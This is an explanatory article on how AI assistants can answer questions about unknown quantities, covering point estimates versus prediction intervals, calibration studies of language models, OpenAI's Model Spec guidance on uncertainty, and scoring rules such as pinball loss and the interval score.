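# Should AI assistants answer forecasting questions with intervals or point estimates?

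## What are the ways to answer a question about an unknown number?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a number that nobody knows yet. A homeowner planning an extension, for example, might ask how many weeks the building permit will take. The assistant can answer in more than one form, and each form commits it to a different claim.

The shortest answer is a point estimate, which is a single number such as "12 weeks". The assistant could also give a range without a probability, such as "usually 10 to 16 weeks". A prediction interval gives a range and the probability that the future value will fall within it, such as "an 80% chance that the permit takes 10 to 16 weeks". The fullest answer is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value. For this homeowner, it might look like these invented numbers, though a real distribution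 would also cover the weeks in between.

| Weeks until the permit arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The shorter answers summarize this table. With only five possible values, a quantile is the first value at which the running total in the last column reaches a given share of the distribution. The total passes 0.5 at 12 weeks, so 12 weeks is the 0.5 quantile, or median. It passes 0.9 at 24 weeks, so a homeowner who wants to be at least 90% sure of having the permit should allow 24 weeks. The probability of an interval is the sum of the probabilities of the values inside it. The probabilities of 10, 12 and 16 weeks add up to 0.80, so "10 to 16 weeks" is an 80% interval. Extending it to 24 weeks raises the probability to 95%.

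### What each answer leaves out

A point estimate on its own hides both the spread and which kind of estimate it is. The table supports at least three reasonable point estimates: 10 weeks is the most likely value (the mode), 12 is the median, and 15.3 is the probability-weighted average (the mean). They differ because the delays all lengthen the wait. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 Bank of England article by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, describes the same ordering for inflation when the risks are mostly on the upside, with the mean above the median and the median above the mode. The Bank's published central projection was the mode. A homeowner who hears only "12 weeks" cannot tell which of the three it is, or that there is a one-in-five chance of waiting 24 weeks or more.

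A range given without a probability can mean different things on different occasions. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 70 and 76°F. The forecaster may be almost certain of that range in settled weather but may give it a probability of only about one half in changeable weather, and the public can't tell which. Language models produce such ranges too. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of how well these models forecast quantities, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1, when asked for the population of Montréal in 2027, gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million. They present this range as a prediction interval that the model offered unprompted, but it lacks the stated confidence level that their own definition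 requires.

Even with a probability attached, an interval leaves out the shape of the distribution. "An 80% chance of 10 to 16 weeks" does not reveal that the other 20% lies entirely on the late side. A central interval leaves equal probability below and above, so anyone who knows that it is central also knows how the remaining probability divides. Murphy and Winkler suggested holding forecasters to such intervals, to make their forecasts easier to compare and more useful. (The permit table is too lumpy to allow one, since more than a third of its probability sits on the lowest value.)

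A single probability expresses everything a forecaster believes about a yes-or-no event such as rain. For a number such as a temperature or a waiting time, only a full probability distribution does that, and it is awkward to use. Murphy and Winkler thought that forecasters did not have time to work out such a distribution every day and that most of the public could not make proper use of one. Their experiment tested only forecasters, so it did not test the claim about the public. They settled on the interval as a compromise that was short enough to print and definite enough to check.

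### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

If the permit arrives in week 24, the 80% interval of 10 to 16 weeks has missed. One miss doesn't make it a bad interval, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five. Only a series of intervals can show whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. The nominal level is the probability stated for an interval, here 80%. Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which for intervals means that coverage equals the nominal level.

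Murphy and Winkler ran this check at the National Weather Service office in Denver between August 1972 and March 1973. Two experienced forecasters gave 50% and 75% intervals for the day's high and low temperatures, built from a series of even bets. Each forecaster first chose a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to fall above or below. He then split the range below that value into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again, and did the same on the upper side. The inner two cuts bound the 50% interval, and the outer two bound the 75% interval. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% intervals 73.5% of the time, close to the nominal levels.

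Two other forecasters instead received intervals of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees, and had to supply the probabilities, which were considerably too high on average. The method may explain this, but with only two people using each method, the cause could equally be the forecasters themselves.

An assistant that answered "between 1 and 500 weeks" to every question about permits would almost never miss, but its answers would be useless. Forecasters therefore also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, whatever the outcome. The Denver intervals were much narrower than intervals taken from past temperature records, and their coverage was also closer to the nominal level. Narrowing an interval without losing calibration takes knowledge of the case at hand, and the scoring formulas for intervals reward both sharpness and calibration.

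### Future values, averages and settled facts

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which estimates a parameter, meaning a fixed feature of a whole population such as its average. Suppose an analyst has the records of 1,000 permits that followed the distribution in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the average wait would run from about 14.8 to 15.8 weeks, and more records would narrow it. But no permit in the table takes 15 weeks, and the homeowner's own wait could still be 10 weeks or 40, however many records the analyst collects. The 95% also means something different, namely that if the analyst drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

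Papers on language models often write "confidence interval" when they mean a prediction interval. Qin and Andriushchenko do so when they define coverage, although they use "prediction interval" nearly everywhere else. Murphy and Winkler use another term, "credible interval", for a range with a degree of belief attached. The name matters less than whether the range describes the next permit or the average of all permits, since someone who mistakes a range for the average for a range for the next permit will plan with far too little slack.

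Forecasting also differs from estimating a fact that is already fixed. The number of permits that the town issued last year is recorded in a register. A range for that number reflects only what the answerer does not know, and checking the register would reduce it to a single value. The date of a permit that the town has yet to grant cannot be looked up. Qin and Andriushchenko try to keep to forecasts. They generated 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and dropped any question that a model could answer by recalling a fact or doing simple arithmetic. They tested only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before September 2025. The separation is still imperfect, since one of their sample questions asks how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in an air crash that had already happened.

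### How a language model produces a number

The language model inside an assistant works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "the permit will take about", the model might give "10" a probability of 0.35, "12" a probability of 0.25, and other tokens smaller probabilities. If the software draws "12", the homeowner sees only that number, though asking again might produce "16". The assistant generates an interval's two bounds and its "80%" in the same way, and nothing in the process requires them to match the probabilities that the model gave to the individual numbers.

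Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. Its probabilities then reflect what people write about permits, which is related to, but not the same as, how long permits take. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, often by rewarding responses that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct, and this can shift the probabilities again. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may have eliminated most alternatives before the final number appears. Researchers can read token probabilities directly, or ask the same question many times and look at the spread of the answers. Qin and Andriushchenko argue that such methods work for questions with a few distinct answers but not for quantities on a continuous scale, which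 is one reason they ask models to write an interval instead.

### Published ranges, from weather to inflation

Forecasters in other fields had to choose between a number and a range long before language models existed. Meteorologists used to credit W. E. Cooke, writing in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that some of the arguments for stating uncertainty are older. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. At the time of the Denver experiment, temperature forecasts were still single numbers or, occasionally, ranges without a probability.

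The Bank of England has tried several forms in turn. From February 1993 it published its inflation forecast as a central line with shading that extended one average past forecast error above and below it. Inflation should therefore have ended up inside the shading only a little more than half the time. According to Britton and colleagues, who worked on the forecasts, the chart drew attention to small movements in the central line, and people often misread the edges of the shading as upper and lower limits.

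In February 1996 the Bank replaced this with the fan chart. At any given date, the darkest band covers a 10% probability. Each lighter pair of bands adds another 10%, until the coloured area reaches 90%. The remaining 10% lies outside the fan, and Britton and colleagues say it is a common mistake to think the fan covers every possibility.

Elder and Kapetanios checked six years of these forecasts in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*. They found that inflation and growth had fallen broadly in line with the charts' bands at most horizons, but considered the sample too small for strong conclusions. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) rate the inflation fans as relatively well calibrated and the growth fans as less so.

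The Bank nevertheless came close to dropping its fan charts. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he recommended dropping the charts because he thought they rested on weak concepts, added little to what the Bank could convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. He still wanted the Bank to publish its record of past errors and describe the risks in words. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", based on past errors alone, while the committee that sets interest rates would describe its view of the balance of risks in words.

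In April 2026, amid an energy shock, the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of that committee, objected that removing the chart does not remove the uncertainty and may suggest more precision than the Bank has.

Bernanke's complaint was mostly not about calibration. Bands can contain roughly the right share of outcomes even if hardly anyone looks at them, and people may find a range helpful even when it is much too narrow. An assistant's intervals therefore need to be tested separately for accuracy and for whether they help the person who asked. Whether someone needs an interval at all depends on what they will do with the answer. A homeowner who is only starting to think about an extension loses little by hearing "12 weeks", but one who must book a builder for a fixed date would benefit from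 knowing that there is a one-in-five chance the permit will take 24 weeks or longer.

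## What do AI assistants do now, and what are they told to do?

Assistants sometimes give a range without being asked for one, as GPT-5.1 did for Montréal's population. According to its full answer, which Qin and Andriushchenko print, the lower end of 4.52 million assumes a decline like the one Quebec's statistics institute projected, and the upper end of 4.96 million assumes that the recent trend continues. GPT-5.1 also noted that its figures were for the metropolitan area and offered to redo them for the city alone.

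The two ends of the range are therefore scenarios, and GPT-5.1 gave no probability that the population will land between them. The range extends 240,000 below the point forecast and 200,000 above it. GPT-5.1 may have treated a large shortfall as more likely than a large surplus, or the asymmetry may just result from the two scenarios it picked.

A range given without a confidence level may be narrower than a reader expects. Qin and Andriushchenko asked two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ranges with and without a stated confidence level. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75% of the time when the prompt specified 90%, and 68% of the time when it specified no level. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%. A reader who took the ranges without a stated level for 90% intervals would therefore have expected them to miss the true value 10% of the time, when they missed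 it about a third of the time.

Both versions of that test asked for a range, so neither measures how often assistants give one without being asked. Qin and Andriushchenko write that "models like GPT-5.1" do so spontaneously, but they print only one answer, from one model. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged with phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. The questions were about settled facts, and ChatGPT has changed since, so the figures may not apply to forecasts today.

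Ulmer and colleagues also examined five commercial models. How often the models used words of doubt or confidence depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. In some cases those words matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, but in others the models expressed more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Round numbers and extra digits

People also judge how exact a number is from its digits. According to the linguistic research that Ulmer and colleagues review, listeners usually take a round number as approximate but a number such as 52 as precise. Saying "50" when the value is 52 is normally acceptable, but saying "52" when it is 50 can seem misleading. Speakers often round for simplicity, and they also round when they don't know the exact value, to commit themselves less.

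"83 days" and "about 12 weeks" are nearly the same forecast for how long a permit will take, but "83 days" sounds as if it came from the planning office. Giving more digits than the evidence supports is called false precision.

Rounding avoids false precision, but it doesn't show how approximate the number is. GPT-5.1 rounded its point forecast for Montréal to the nearest 10,000 people, but its range was 440,000 people wide. Someone who heard only "about 4.76 million" would have no reason to expect errors that large. Similarly, "about 12 weeks" might suggest 11 to 13 weeks.

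Language models round too, at least when they are wrong. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of things such as cities or phone numbers. In their initial experiments, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of 10, and for some models the share was close to 100%. With random last digits, it would have been about 10%.

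The paper concludes that models resort to round numbers when they are uncertain. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how often models were wrong, and a model can be wrong without showing any doubt. The task also differs from forecasting, because the model could have worked out the exact length of the list.

Models also round their stated probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This resembles the Denver task with intervals of fixed width. The paper calculated the true probabilities from US life tables.

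Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gave a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases on average. The other models, which Michael and colleagues call chat models, did so in 91.4% of cases on average. Individual models vary a good deal around these averages.

| Model | Type | Stated probabilities that were multiples of 5% | Average gap between stated and true probability (percentage points) |
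|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 98.8% | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 90.1% | 4.0 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 69.8% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 29.0% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 18.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 100% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 100% | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 100% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 100% | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 99.5% | 18.5 |
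| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 48.9% | 9.8 |

Rounding seems to depend on the developer as well as the type of model. Both Claude reasoning models rounded at least 90% of the time, while each Gemini model rounded less than any other model of its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing whole percentages at random.

The rounding looks like a small flaw, although Michael and colleagues call it a key one in asking models to report their own uncertainty. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a probability by at most 2.5 points, whereas the chat models' average gap was 15 points. Finer digits also don't guarantee a better probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded about half as often as GPT-4o, but its probabilities were slightly further from the truth.

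The habit of rounding to multiples of 5% seems to arise when a model writes its confidence down. Michael and colleagues could also read the probabilities that GPT-4o and the two Llama models assigned to the answer tokens, and fewer than 1% of those were multiples of 5%.

### What OpenAI asks for

Developers also write down how they want their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The Spec sets out what OpenAI intends, and a model may not always comply.

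The wording discussed here comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no change to the guidance on numbers. The current wording may still differ, because the August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for models that predate reasoning.

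The document briefly addresses numerical ranges. When a model is unsure of a quantity, OpenAI wants it to use round numbers and words such as "about", and allows it to give a range "when appropriate". For example, a model asked how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" is a violation. OpenAI doesn't explain when a range is appropriate or how wide it should be.

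Under a second instruction, the model should avoid quantifying its uncertainty, for example with percentages or confidence intervals, unless a user or developer asks. A range also quantifies uncertainty, so the two instructions are in tension. The most natural reading is that a model may answer "10 to 16 weeks" by default but should not add "with 80% probability".

This makes the default a range without a probability, the kind of forecast that Murphy and Winkler criticized in 1974. The Montréal answer fits the guidance closely, with rounded figures and a "plausible range" that has no stated probability. The match doesn't prove that the guidance produced the answer, since people also write ranges this way and models learn from human writing.

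Instead of percentages, OpenAI suggests conversational phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". These are easy to read but vague. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The same review reports that people tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words but hearing it in numbers, although speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis often choose numbers too, especially when the consequences are serious. OpenAI does ask for "more explicit expressions of uncertainty" when the stakes are high, but its default against percentages still applies.

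OpenAI's examples are not entirely consistent about how precisely to state numbers. In one, a model is allowed to search the web for the population of Paraguay and answer "approximately 6,972,807". The answer includes its source and date, which may be why OpenAI accepts it, but nobody knows a country's population to the exact person. By the standard of the megafauna example, "about 7 million" would be better.

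Under OpenAI's rules, developers' and users' instructions take priority over the guidance on uncertainty. A homeowner who asks for an 80% interval should therefore get one, but this is little help to people who don't know they can ask.

### The permit question under these rules

OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works well for questions with one correct reply. OpenAI's examples include the MD5 hash of a word, a fixed string of 32 characters computed from that word. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the memorized hash of a common word is a minor fault, but guessing a hash the model has not memorized is a violation, even with "I believe" in front.

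The ranking is harder to apply to the permit. Under the table's invented probabilities, an unhedged "12 weeks" has a 25% chance of being exactly right and a 75% chance of being wrong, though a homeowner whose permit arrives in week 10 might not call it wrong. "Usually 10 to 16 weeks" has an 80% chance of being right, but it presumably counts as hedged. The ranking orders the outcomes without giving them values, so it doesn't show whether a 25% chance of the best outcome makes up for a 75% chance of the worst.

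Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI asks for accurate answers "with as much certainty as possible", which favors "12 weeks". But it also tells models to communicate uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, which favors warning a homeowner who is about to book a builder.

The honesty rules, which have higher authority than the guidance on uncertainty, also support a warning. They forbid a model from deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. This would apply to an assistant that identified the risk of a long delay in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, though it would not clearly apply to one that never considered the risk.

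Changes to ChatGPT show the same tension. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. When a homeowner asks "how many weeks will the permit take?", the need for a warning about slow permits depends on their plans, which the question doesn't include.

The assistant could ask a clarifying question, but OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and generally prefers a model to attempt an answer and mention what would improve it. For the permit, the assistant might say, "About 12 weeks, and usually 10 to 16. If you're booking a builder for a fixed date, allow 24." This answer is direct, uses round numbers, and warns of the delay without a percentage. But it leaves out the 5% chance of a 40-week wait, and a homeowner who wants to know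 how safe 24 weeks is would have to ask.

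## How are point and interval forecasts scored?

When the permit arrives, the homeowner can compare the actual wait with the assistant's answer. Statisticians turn each comparison into a penalty and average the penalties over many forecasts. The penalty formula also affects the answers, because a forecaster who knows it can pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty.

### The best single number depends on the penalty

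The simplest penalty counts an answer as wrong unless it is exactly right. With the permit table's probabilities, the best answer under this penalty is the mode, 10 weeks, although it has a 65% chance of being wrong. Absolute error is the number of weeks between the forecast and the actual wait, and its average is lowest when the forecast is the median, 12 weeks. Squared error is the square of that number, so an error of 10 weeks is penalized 100 times as much as an error of one week. The rare 40-week wait therefore counts heavily, and the best answer rises to the mean, 15.3 weeks.

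| Answer | Chance of not being exactly right | Average absolute error (weeks) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks (mode) | 65% | 5.3 | 82.6 |
| 12 weeks (median) | 75% | 4.7 | 65.4 |
| 15.3 weeks (mean) | 100% | 5.4 | 54.5 |

Forecasters minimize their average absolute error by giving the median. Suppose a forecaster raises an answer slightly from 10 weeks. The error shrinks if the permit takes longer than 10 weeks, which has a 65% chance, and grows otherwise, so the average error falls. Once the answer reaches 12 weeks, the chance that the permit takes longer is only 40%, so raising the answer further increases the average error.

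Businesses often divide the absolute error by the actual value to get a percentage. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a survey in which 52% of respondents used this measure. It tends to favor forecasts that are much too low, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Dividing by the forecast instead favors high answers and would raise the best answer for the permit to 16 weeks.

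Gneiting uses a simulation of a volatile asset price to show how misleading a penalty can be when it doesn't match the forecast. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true mean each day. Another always answered 5, and a third always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had the lowest squared error. But the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a far lower percentage error, and the constant 5 did best when the error was divided by the forecast. The informed forecaster lost on those three penalties because she reported the mean, which is the best forecast for squared error but not for them. When Gneiting let her choose a separate answer for each penalty, neither of the others beat her on any of them.

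Gneiting concludes that requesting "some" point forecast and then grading it with "some" score is "not a meaningful endeavor". The person asking should either say in advance how errors will be penalized or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile. The homeowner who asks "how many weeks will the permit take?" does neither. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is "rarely evident" which feature of the distribution a point forecast should report. Two assistants with identical beliefs could therefore report different features, answering "10 weeks" and "15 weeks", and the homeowner would think that they disagreed.

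### Pinball loss

A homeowner who wants to be 90% sure of having the permit needs the 0.9 quantile. To score a forecast of a quantile, statisticians use a penalty that treats errors above and below it differently. This is pinball loss, also called check loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (the Greek letter tau), and an actual value y, it is:

τ × (y − q) if the actual value is above the forecast

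(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the actual value is below the forecast

At the 0.9 level, each week the permit takes beyond the forecast adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each week it arrives early adds 0.1. The permit table shows the average penalties.

| Forecast (weeks) | Average cost from late permits | Average cost from early permits | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.60 | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.31 | 2.47 |
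| 24 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The lowest average is at 24 weeks, which is the 0.9 quantile. The same reasoning that led to the median explains why. Let F(q) be the probability that the actual value is at or below q. Raising the forecast by a small amount saves τ per week if the actual value lies above it, which has probability 1 − F(q). It costs 1 − τ per week otherwise. The average loss therefore changes at this rate:

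(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

While F(q) is below τ, this is negative, so raising the forecast lowers the average loss. Once F(q) exceeds τ, raising the forecast increases the average loss. The average loss is lowest where F(q) reaches τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

At the 0.5 level, the loss is 0.5 for each week of error in either direction, so pinball loss is half the absolute error. The median therefore minimizes expected absolute error for the same reason that every quantile minimizes expected pinball loss at its own level. Statisticians also use pinball loss to build forecasts. In *Generative Regression with IQ-BART*, O'Hagan and Ročková (2025) use it at randomly chosen levels to fit a model that learns every quantile, and thus the whole predictive distribution.

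### The interval score

Each bound of a central interval is a quantile. If α (alpha) is the probability left outside the interval, the nominal level is 1 − α, the lower bound L is the α/2 quantile, and the upper bound U is the 1 − α/2 quantile. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the bounds are the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

Adding the pinball losses for the two bounds gives a score for the interval. If the actual value y lies inside, the lower bound costs (α/2) × (y − L) and the upper bound costs (α/2) × (U − y). Together they cost (α/2) × (U − L), wherever y falls inside the interval. If y lies outside, the total rises by exactly the distance between y and the nearer bound. Multiplying everything by 2/α gives the interval score:

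S = (U − L) + (2/α) × max(L − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − U, 0)

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are zero unless the outcome falls outside the interval, and they grow with its distance from the interval. For an 80% interval, 2/α is 10, so each unit of that distance adds as much to the score as ten units of width. The equivalent is 20 units of width for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval.

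Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. Many papers call it the Winkler score, after the same Winkler who ran the Denver experiment with Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of their formula because they treat scores as rewards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better.

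The interval score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. This follows from pinball loss, which is lowest on average when each bound is at its own quantile. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 80% interval that matches this belief extends 19.2 on either side of the mean. If the belief is right, a much narrower or wider interval would score worse on average.

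| Reported interval | Width | Average penalty for misses | Expected score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 10.0 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 26% |
| 80.8 to 119.2 | 38.4 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 80% |
| 60 to 140 | 80.0 | 0.4 | 80.4 | 99% |

The honest interval has the lowest expected score of any interval, including those not centered on 100. The narrow interval is 28.4 narrower but adds 62.1 in penalties. The wide interval almost never misses, but it is more than twice as wide as the honest one.

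An interval that is too narrow can score better or worse than one that is too wide, depending on the confidence level. Halving a calibrated 80% interval raises the expected score from 52.6 to 66.6 (lower is better), while doubling it raises the score to 77.3. At the 95% level, where misses are penalized more heavily, halving the interval raises the score from 70 to 133, while doubling it raises the score only to 118. Forecasters who all tend to give overly narrow intervals could therefore rank differently at 80% and at 95%.

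### Intervals for counts and lopsided distributions

For the permit, "10 to 16 weeks" has exactly an 80% chance of being right, and its expected score at the 80% level is 30. Extending the interval to "10 to 24 weeks" improves the expected score to 22, even though its chance of being right is then 95% rather than 80%.

The longer interval scores better because its upper bound is the 0.9 quantile. An upper bound of 16 weeks leaves a 20% chance of a later permit, and some of those permits would be very late. "10 to 16 weeks" is the shortest interval that contains 80% of the probability, which is a different target from a central interval. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that no proper score exists for shortest intervals for many realistic kinds of distribution, so a forecaster can't count on being rewarded for reporting them.

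Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for central intervals, the interval score is the only proper score of the usual form, apart from rescaled versions, that treats misses above and below the interval alike and stays the same when the forecast and outcome shift by the same amount.

The permit example also shows that an honest forecaster's intervals can cover more than their stated level. When a quantity takes only a few values, there may be no central interval with exactly 80% coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, which have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2 and 0 to 3 are both valid answers at the 80% level, and both have an expected score of 3. The first covers 80% of outcomes and the second covers all of them. A test that requires exactly 80% coverage could therefore reject a perfect forecaster. For such quantities, comparing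 average scores is safer.

### Why coverage alone can be gamed

Coverage is easier to explain than the interval score, but it is also easy to manipulate. If a forecaster always gave ranges as wide as "between 1 and 500 weeks", a coverage check would at least show that they were right more than 80% of the time. But a forecaster could reach exactly 80% by answering eight of every ten questions with an enormous range and the other two with a tiny range that is sure to miss, and none of the ten answers would be useful.

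Checking the average width as well would catch this forecaster, but it would miss some others. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changed from step to step and compared three ways of giving 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts.

| How the interval was set | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
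| The same interval every time, from the long-run distribution | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Chosen to minimize average width at 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method in the last row does best on coverage and average width. It shrinks the interval to a single point when uncertainty is highest, because covering the outcome would then take the most width, and makes up the lost coverage when uncertainty is low. Someone who relied on it would get no warning when they most needed one. The interval score reveals this problem because it also depends on how far outside the interval each outcome falls.

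Scoring an interval by its width plus a fixed penalty for a miss doesn't solve this either. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, found that penalties of this kind can lead to paradoxical answers. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a miss and 0.01 for each unit of width. For the normal belief with a standard deviation of 15, the best interval is about 42 wide and has 84% coverage, which seems reasonable. With a standard deviation of 50, however, an 80% interval would be 128 wide and its average penalty would be 1.48. A single point would have a penalty of only 1, even though it is certain to miss, so the more uncertain forecaster does best by reporting no uncertainty. Under the interval score at the 80% level, the average penalty would be 399 for the same point and about 175 for the 80% interval.

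Counting hits works when the interval's width is fixed in advance. If any answer within four weeks of the outcome counts as right, the forecaster can only choose where to center an eight-week window, and a window centered anywhere from 12 to 14 weeks has an 80% chance of containing the permit's actual time. Brehmer and Gneiting show that counting hits is essentially the only proper score for intervals of fixed length. But with a fixed length, the forecaster can't use the interval to show how uncertain the answer is.

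### Sharpness subject to calibration

Forecasters often summarize the goal as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, a principle from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). The stated probabilities should first match how often events happen, and among forecasts that do, narrower ones are better.

Calibration here must require more than correct overall coverage. Otherwise, the method that shrank its intervals at the worst moments would count as ideal. One practical check is to measure coverage separately for different groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the answer for 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones would have 80% coverage overall if the groups were the same size, but the intervals would be too wide for the easy questions and too narrow for the hard ones.

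With real forecasts, too, the intervals with the best average score can miss the intended coverage. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest in 2000. Each came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs differed too little from one another, so intervals based on their spread were too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery had to multiply the spread by 2.11 to get 90% coverage, but the average interval score was best with a multiplier of 1.72, where coverage was still below 90%. Reporting the true quantiles would achieve both the best expected score and the right coverage. Here, though, the same multiplier was applied to every forecast, including some whose five runs happened to agree almost exactly, and no single value was right for all of them.

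### What one outcome can show

A single score is little more informative about a forecaster than a single miss. In the normal example, the interval from 95 to 105 is far too narrow, but it would still score better than the honest interval on the roughly 40% of questions where the outcome lands near 100. Its average score is poor because of the other 60%.

Even with 20 questions, coverage depends a lot on chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent 80% intervals will usually get between 12 and 19 of them right, or 60% to 95%. With 1,000 intervals, coverage would normally be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%. If the questions are related, for instance because one economic shock affects many of them, misses tend to occur together, so even a large sample is less reliable than its size suggests.

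Forecasters should be compared on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, so a score may depend more on the cases than on the forecaster's skill. For example, an assistant that gives narrow, accurate intervals for next week's temperature is not necessarily a better forecaster than one that gives wide intervals for next year's oil price.

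### Scoring several intervals or a whole distribution

One interval describes only two points of a distribution, so some forecasters give several intervals at different levels. Groups forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths did this during the pandemic. To score such forecasts, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score. For K intervals and a median m, it is:

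WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × S over all K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

Multiplying each interval score S by α/2 cancels the 2/α in its formula and leaves the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all the reported quantiles. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater data, uses 11 intervals and calls the weighted interval score "the de facto standard" among epidemic forecasters.

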